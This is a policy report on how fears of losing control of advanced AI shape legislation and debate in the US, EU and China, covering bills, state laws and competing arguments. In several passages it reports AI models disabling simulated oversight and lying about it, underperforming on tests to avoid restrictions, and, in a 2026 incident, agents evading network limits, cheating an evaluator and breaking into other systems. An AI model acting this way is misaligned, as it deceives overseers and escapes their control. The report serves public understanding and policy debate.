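# How fears of losing control of advanced AI enter policy debates in China, the EU and the US

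## The concern and the routes by which it reaches government

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme effort or losses, or not at all. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, each raised the possibility decades ago. It remained mostly a specialists' topic until 2023, the year after ChatGPT brought capable AI to the general public. Since then, legislators, regulators and heads of government in the United States, China and the European Union have had to judge the concern for themselves, and they have reached different conclusions.

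### What the terms mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared vocabulary. It is part of a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. China and the EU nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but the United States is not listed as having done so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Others use the term more loosely, for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, so a claim that AGI is near depends a good deal on the definition used.

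Their glossary has no entry for superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems, whatever the cause. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

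Loss of control is one possible cause of catastrophe, and misuse by people is another. When a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware, the system is doing what its user wants. In the typical loss-of-control case, no person wants the outcome, which is why Bengio and colleagues class misuse as "malicious use" and loss of control as a "malfunction". The categories overlap slightly, because someone could deliberately free an AI system from its restrictions, out of malice or a belief that it deserves freedom. The distinction matters for policy because police and intelligence services already know how to look for the culprit in a case of misuse, while loss of control directs attention to the companies that build and deploy the system.

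Even people who take the danger seriously use "loss of control" for events of very different severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use. Under a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, a system need only deviate from its operators' rules to qualify, and ordinary chatbots already do this. Scientists who met in Shanghai the same year, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, reserved the phrase for systems outside anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible.

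Stix and colleagues suggest sorting cases by how many people an event harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard it is to stop. They call an easily contained mishap a "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. They fear that officials who hear "loss of control" applied to small mishaps will stop believing it.

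Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the problem is more basic, because most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Systems far below superintelligence could cause such a loss by disrupting something people depend on, such as the food supply. The definition is coherent, but it also covers many ordinary institutional failures, whereas the political debate has mostly been about AI systems that people cannot rein in.

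### The argument and the evidence for it

Stripped down, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems that can plan and act on their own, over long periods, about as well as people or better.
2. Some of those systems will pursue goals that differ from what their developers intended. Researchers call this misalignment.
3. Correction or shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal, so a capable misaligned system will tend to evade both, for instance by hiding what it does or copying itself elsewhere.
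4. If such a system can reach things that matter, the harm could be severe and permanent, with human extinction as the extreme case.

Misalignment is the best-documented of these. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour rather than writing down its goals, and the reward can fail to produce the goals they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly. Both cases show that a system can do well in training without learning what its developers wanted.

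Until recently, the evidence on evasion came only from laboratories. Models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then gave false accounts of what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on ability tests when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control and, in particular, could not operate autonomously for long periods.

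That judgement predates the events of summer 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that no human directed the individual steps. Researchers had long held that three things must coincide before people lose control: an AI system has the wrong goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it room to do so. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that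 all three were now present together in a real system.

The episode was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because people stopped the activity. It comes much closer to meeting the looser definition used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might come. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had mistaken a failure of corporate oversight for a technical mystery.

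Expert opinion on the whole chain ranges from "implausible" to "plausible, up to and including extinction". Sceptics argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to differing expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. Deployment matters because a customer-service chatbot and an agent with broad access to a cloud computing platform might contain the same model, but only the agent could use that access to spread to other computers.

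### Why a known danger may produce no policy

Governments can know about a danger for decades and do nothing. The American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on US health and transport policy. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Officials notice some problems and ignore others. Specialists circulate and revise proposals, often for years before anybody in power wants one. Political conditions change with elections, new appointments, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Policy becomes likely when officials are paying attention to a problem, a proposal is ready and political conditions favour it, and that opportunity tends to be short.

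Sometimes a focusing event, a sudden and visible occurrence such as a plane crash, makes a problem hard for officials to ignore. More often, people whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend time, money or reputation attaching a favoured proposal to whatever problem has officials' attention. In Kingdon's account, advocates of urban mass transit offered it as a remedy for traffic congestion, then for pollution, and then for energy shortages. Something similar can happen with AI, so a bill that cites loss of control is weak evidence that its backers were worried about loss of control to begin with.

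Officials usually learn that a problem is serious from figures such as deaths, losses and accident rates, but no such figures exist for loss of control of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and also warn that governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work. Testing models before release is an obvious proposal, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the results harder to trust.

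How people describe a problem also affects which remedies look sensible. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants international action to halt or strictly regulate development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees stagnation as the danger and regulation as part of it. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from harm to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a technology. The comparison uses only one text per camp, so it can show which proposals go with which story, but not whether any government acted on the story. The paper also cites an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and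 disruptive but drew different national plans from that premise.

Kingdon studied only the American government, half a century ago. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and in the EU the European Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. His scheme therefore works better as a set of questions (who has noticed the problem, what policies have been proposed, and who in power wants them) than as a prediction.

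### Routes into government, and how far each one goes

The concern reaches officials by several routes, often at the same time. Experts advise governments, as Bengio did on 23 September 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, when he said that AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human committed them. Legislators hold hearings, at which company heads and scientists testify, and sometimes pass statutes. Standards bodies work more slowly and less visibly, turning general instructions such as "assess the risk" into procedures an engineer can follow. Leaders give speeches, and in China ministries and companies can take their priorities from a phrase used at the top of the Communist Party. Campaigners write open letters, lobby and organise voters. Incidents can prompt unplanned discussion and also give experts material for their advice, as when Bengio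 opened his speech with that summer's events.

The concern can reach government by any of these routes and may still change very little, so it helps to distinguish between a mention, a duty and enforcement. A mention is a passage in a speech, strategy, declaration or bill that names the concern. A duty requires companies to address it. Enforcement means that an authority checks whether they did and acts when they did not.

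California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, imposes a duty. Stix and colleagues note that it lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most capable models must identify, respond to and report. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, but it counts as a mention because a bill binds nobody until Congress passes it. The EU's code of practice requires companies to assess and mitigate loss of control as a "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The code is harder to classify because companies choose whether to sign it, but it counts as a duty because the AI Act behind it is binding law. Regulators could fully enforce that duty only from mid-2026.

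Companies' own safety policies fall outside the scale. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, and several of the policies cover loss of control. Because these policies are voluntary, companies can usually withdraw them. There is a similar doubt about legal duties backed by fines that no regulator has ever imposed, since nobody yet knows whether they will be enforced.

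### The two statements of 2023

Two public statements, ten weeks apart, gave the American, Chinese and European debates a common starting point. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

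Loss of control was only one of the letter's themes. It raised questions about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace people, and finally about whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also proposed, among other measures, new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market.

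American signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Elon Musk. Signatories from the EU included the roboticist Raja Chatila and the computer scientist Laurence Devillers (both at the Sorbonne), Luc Steels in Brussels and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed. He was the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, a set of ethical guidelines.

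On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the most severe worries easier to voice and to show people who held them how many others did. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should address this risk as well as immediate ones such as misinformation.

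In Kingdon's terms, the sentence raised a problem without proposing a remedy, whereas the March letter had tied the problem to a specific and burdensome demand. That may be why the heads of the leading companies could sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all did. None of them is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed for the letter calling for a pause.

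TechNode, in *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), counted three people from China among the first 370 or so names: Yi Zeng again, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University. The Center for AI Safety's list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. From the EU, it includes Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner who works in Grenoble, and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief at a peace institute in Vienna. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels could all find people from their own side on the list. The Americans included a sitting member of Congress, Ted Lieu, and the executives whose products were at issue, whereas the four Chinese scientists were all academics.

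## American advocates of law on loss of control

Ted Lieu, the congressman who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, now sponsors a bill that would let the US government order a company to shut down an AI system. Some of the executives who signed with him have also called for more government oversight. American advocates of legislation differ widely on how much they want. Some would settle for better disclosure, while two progressive members of Congress propose prison terms for people who build superintelligence. But the advocates largely agree on why the law should come before proof of the danger.

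### The argument for acting first

The advocates' argument starts with how fast AI could advance. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers warned that AI could soon automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among them. All of them wrote in a personal capacity. They fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round.

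Their evidence includes data from Anthropic, where AI was doing 1% of research and development with little human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. By some tentative estimates, AI could complete months-long research projects on its own by mid-2028. The researchers expect this to bring faster medical cures, but they also fear that people could lose control of AI systems, which at the extreme could lead to human extinction. The figures measure AI's share of the work rather than how much faster the research goes, so they are better evidence for the trend the researchers warn about than for its timing.

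Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens AI companies' position to a puzzle in game theory in which all of them might be better off going slower, but any company that slows alone loses ground to the rest. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, concludes that voluntary restraint cannot be enough. "All it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, he wrote in an essay that Stanton (2026) summarised in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

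Legislatures are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If a law takes years to write and the dangerous period lasts months, a government that waits for proof will not have a law ready in time.

The argument assumes that loss of control is possible, even if catastrophe is unlikely, that it would be very hard to undo and come with little warning, and that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Advocates who accept these premises propose remedies of very different strength. Disclosure rules require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report incidents to an authority. Outside testing lets someone other than the developer judge the model, and its effect depends heavily on whether a bad result can stop a release. A shutdown power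 allows officials to act against a system that is already running. Pacing limits how fast the whole industry improves its models. A ban would forbid anyone to build systems above a certain level of ability.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

Slowing AI development had little support inside AI companies until the summer of 2026. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for help building tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

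The letter's signatories say their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that capabilities will then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need the option to buy time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

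The tools would have to let rivals check on each other. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, wanted to start with more openness in the United States about training runs and models that companies use only internally, then build the capacity for agreements that other countries could verify. His colleague Geoff Penington pointed out that companies may breach antitrust law if they agree among themselves to go slower.

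The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and relayed a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signers included an unusual number of senior employees, among them Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios.

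Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was far too soft. He complained that ordinary readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but thought it was justified because it attracted so many signatories. The 2023 extinction statement, by contrast, had named the worst outcome but proposed no remedy.

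Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for a change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the July incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents just as misaligned but more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and no published calculation supports it.

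The September plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could confirm that the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified.

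Amodei also defended having rejected a pause in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers current models worth studying and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry set its own limits, all the more when the proposal came from the company in the lead. That is an argument for legislation, and Amodei's next essay was about legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, built on five principles:

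1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model for dangers that include loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, through a defined administrative process.
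3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes this as a set of capability thresholds, beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety.

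The second principle is the largest concession because it would let officials stop work that the public never sees. Most earlier proposals applied when a company released a model, but the danger that worries Amodei could arise while a company uses an unreleased model for research.

Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between the 14-day wait and the proposed legal one is consistent with Amodei's claim that a company can be more cautious when its rivals have to match it, but does not prove it, since Anthropic could have chosen a longer wait.

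Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposals therefore include tighter controls on chip exports to China. They do not specify how regulators would measure capability or decide whether safety had kept up with it, though any law to pace AI development would depend on both.

### California, New York and Illinois

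The states acted before Congress. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener got Senate Bill 1047 through the legislature. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took over 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to make sure they could fully shut down their models, write a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", broadly meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules belonged in federal law.

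Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where people used a model, so a large model doing something trivial would have faced strict standards. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He added that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which left Wiener room to propose another bill.

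Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year later. It drops the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

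Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- there is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

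The definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control and thereby contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Companies must therefore plan for loss of control in their frameworks. The reporting duty is narrower because a loss of control counts only once someone is hurt, so the clause on deception is the only one likely to produce an early warning. OpenAI's agents injured nobody in the summer of 2026, and part of what they did took place during a cybersecurity evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether such an episode has to be reported.

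New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was similarly softened. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. It also required developers to report incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, if these showed a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

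| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
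| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Loss of control | Described, without the phrase: a model acting on its own in a way that raises the risk of critical harm | Named as an incident if it causes death or injury | Largely California's wording |

Illinois has adopted one of the requirements that California dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check what a company discloses about itself. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

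The sponsors of these laws do not consider them sufficient. On 3 September 2026, five legislators (Bores, Gounardes, Wiener and two from Illinois) asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with third parties to verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They still wanted government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Their proposal relies on voluntary cooperation, which the argument from competition gives reason to doubt.

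### Congress

Congress rarely discussed superintelligence before June 2025, when the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes how far members strayed from the theme of beating China. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent superintelligent actor that the whole world would have to face. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Raja Krishnamoorthi was preparing a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about automated AI research and a year later co-sponsored Lieu's bill.

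That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would estimate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios and other dangers, then propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Because the bill defines loss of control broadly, the department itself would have to separate trivial cases from grave ones. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and has not become law.

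Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), Lieu argued that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users' access to it and shut it down completely. After an incident, companies would have to preserve records, including the model's weights, for investigators.

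Under a bipartisan bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), loss of control is one of the emergencies that would allow the government to step in. The secretary of homeland security would make the decision after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary could start with a milder step than a shutdown, such as throttling the model or restricting access. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules and decide which models and incidents fall under them.

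Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes which systems and incidents the bill would cover. A system would qualify only if it cost over $100 million in computing to train and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but only if it occurred outside structured testing and involved a system they offer to others. The July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The revenue requirement would also leave out brand-new models, because they have no earnings from the previous year.

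Even with those gaps closed, a kill switch works only while the company runs the model on computers it controls. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The bill's supporters present it as a modest first step. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who also testified at the June 2025 hearing. Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is milder and would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

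The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled in full on 23 September. It grew out of an October 2025 call by the Future of Life Institute to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the call had more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The bill is stricter than the call because its prohibition would be permanent.

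*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had rules in place. The department would review models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Penalties could include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and loss of the right to do business for companies. Common Dreams quoted Casar complaining that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

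Their bill defines superintelligence as any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or any that somebody could easily modify to that level. Most researchers would call a system that merely matches people AGI. The ban would therefore start well below what the word superintelligence suggests, and close to what the leading companies say they are trying to build. A few employees of those companies support the ban anyway. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, as saying that the most likely outcome of the present path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

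None of these federal bills has become law. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still before the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

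They will do so in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers and Lieu is part of the House leadership. Lieu is already drafting another bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure. Like Amodei, he wants federal rules to leave the states free to go further. President Trump remains the main obstacle. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted, which would leave supporters needing a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate, having seen the consequences of their inaction.

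### Is the harm too speculative to regulate?

Newsom's veto message contains a reasonable version of this objection. A legislature that regulates a harm nobody has seen must guess which systems will cause it, and may burden the wrong ones. It also cannot tell whether its rules work, because one would expect a year without a catastrophe under good rules, bad rules or none. According to an analysis in Lawfare, many bills treat AI as a fixed technology, and definitions written for present models may not fit later ones. Several of the laws and bills above use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which will become a poorer measure of what a model can do as developers get more capability from each operation.

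The advocates' best reply is that much of what they propose would produce the missing evidence. Incident reports and outside tests could show that models rarely evade control, which would give lawmakers grounds to relax the rules. Amodei accepts this implication, writing that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger" as well. Sceptics who want an empirical basis for regulation therefore have little reason to oppose a duty to report.

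Advocates can also point out that, since the veto, a model has broken out of its test environment and attacked another company. This was a hypothetical case in 2024 but had happened by the summer of 2026, so concerns about evasion are no longer pure speculation. The incident is much weaker evidence on whether a more capable system would do irreversible harm, which is still a forecast.

Soares argues more boldly that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, without waiting for agreement. The comparison is good on the burden of proof. But engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, and the authorities can reopen it after repairs, whereas the estimates for AI are expert judgements that range from about 2% to over 90%, with no agreed method behind them. An incident report burdens a company little if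 the danger proves imaginary. Under a permanent ban, society would give up everything that systems as able as people might have done for it, so Sanders and Casar have to show that the danger is probable, and they can cite opinions but no measurements to support that claim.

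## The American case for winning the race first

Trump administration officials argue that the gravest danger is China leading in AI, rather than the loss of control that worries Amodei, Sanders and Lieu. They say that rules which slow American companies make a Chinese lead more likely. This argument has guided most executive policy since January 2025. Accepting it does not require ruling out loss of control, and some people who make it expect superintelligence soon and worry about it, although Trump calls such worries a hoax.

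### The argument, premise by premise

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, gives a short version of this argument that he often hears. In this version, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't do so unless China also slows down, which China won't do. The first step grants what advocates of legislation most want to establish, yet the argument still concludes against them. The conclusion therefore depends on the claims about China, and a full defence of it needs at least four premises.

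The first argument for winning the race is that the leading country will gain wealth and military power, and will set the terms on which everyone else uses AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made this case at a September 2025 hearing, published as *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026). He called the race "existential" for the American economy and American values. Many Democrats also want the US to lead. At the same hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed a "tech-NATO" that would spread American standards.

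The second premise is that China would use its lead badly. Cruz expected "an order built on surveillance and coercion". The premise can hold even if American companies and presidents are not especially trustworthy, as long as elections, courts and a free press restrain them more than anything restrains the Chinese Communist Party.

The third premise is that America could lose its lead, and that restraint at home would not bind other countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes the belief that China already has the talent, political will and long-term investment, and lacks mainly the best chips. It is hard to know whether China would slow down for its own reasons. Trump wrote on 14 September 2026 that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would not stand in AI's way, but Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, noted that Trump did not say where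 Xi had announced it.

The last premise is that a treaty would not help. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. The institute expects that American companies would mostly obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War as precedents. But arms-control negotiators usually assume that the other side will cheat if it can, which is why they ask for inspections. The premise is strong as long as nobody can verify what a rival is training, and it would weaken if the tools that AI company employees asked for in July 2026 turned out to work.

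Advocates of winning the race also have a reply to people who fear loss of control. They argue that a misaligned system built in China would endanger Americans too, and that a company with a comfortable lead can spend time on safety that it could not spend in a close race. Trump made a looser version of this point in Ireland on 13 September, when he suggested that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

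This is probably the best argument for the position. It works only if the leader eventually gives up some of the lead, and advocates of the race seldom say when that should happen. Amodei accepts most of their premises but proposes giving up some of the lead now. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the lead is and whether Amodei's proposed wait between models would erase it. Thompson notes that China is well behind in computing power and data centres, which suggests that the US has some room to wait.

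### Would the first country to superintelligence win for good?

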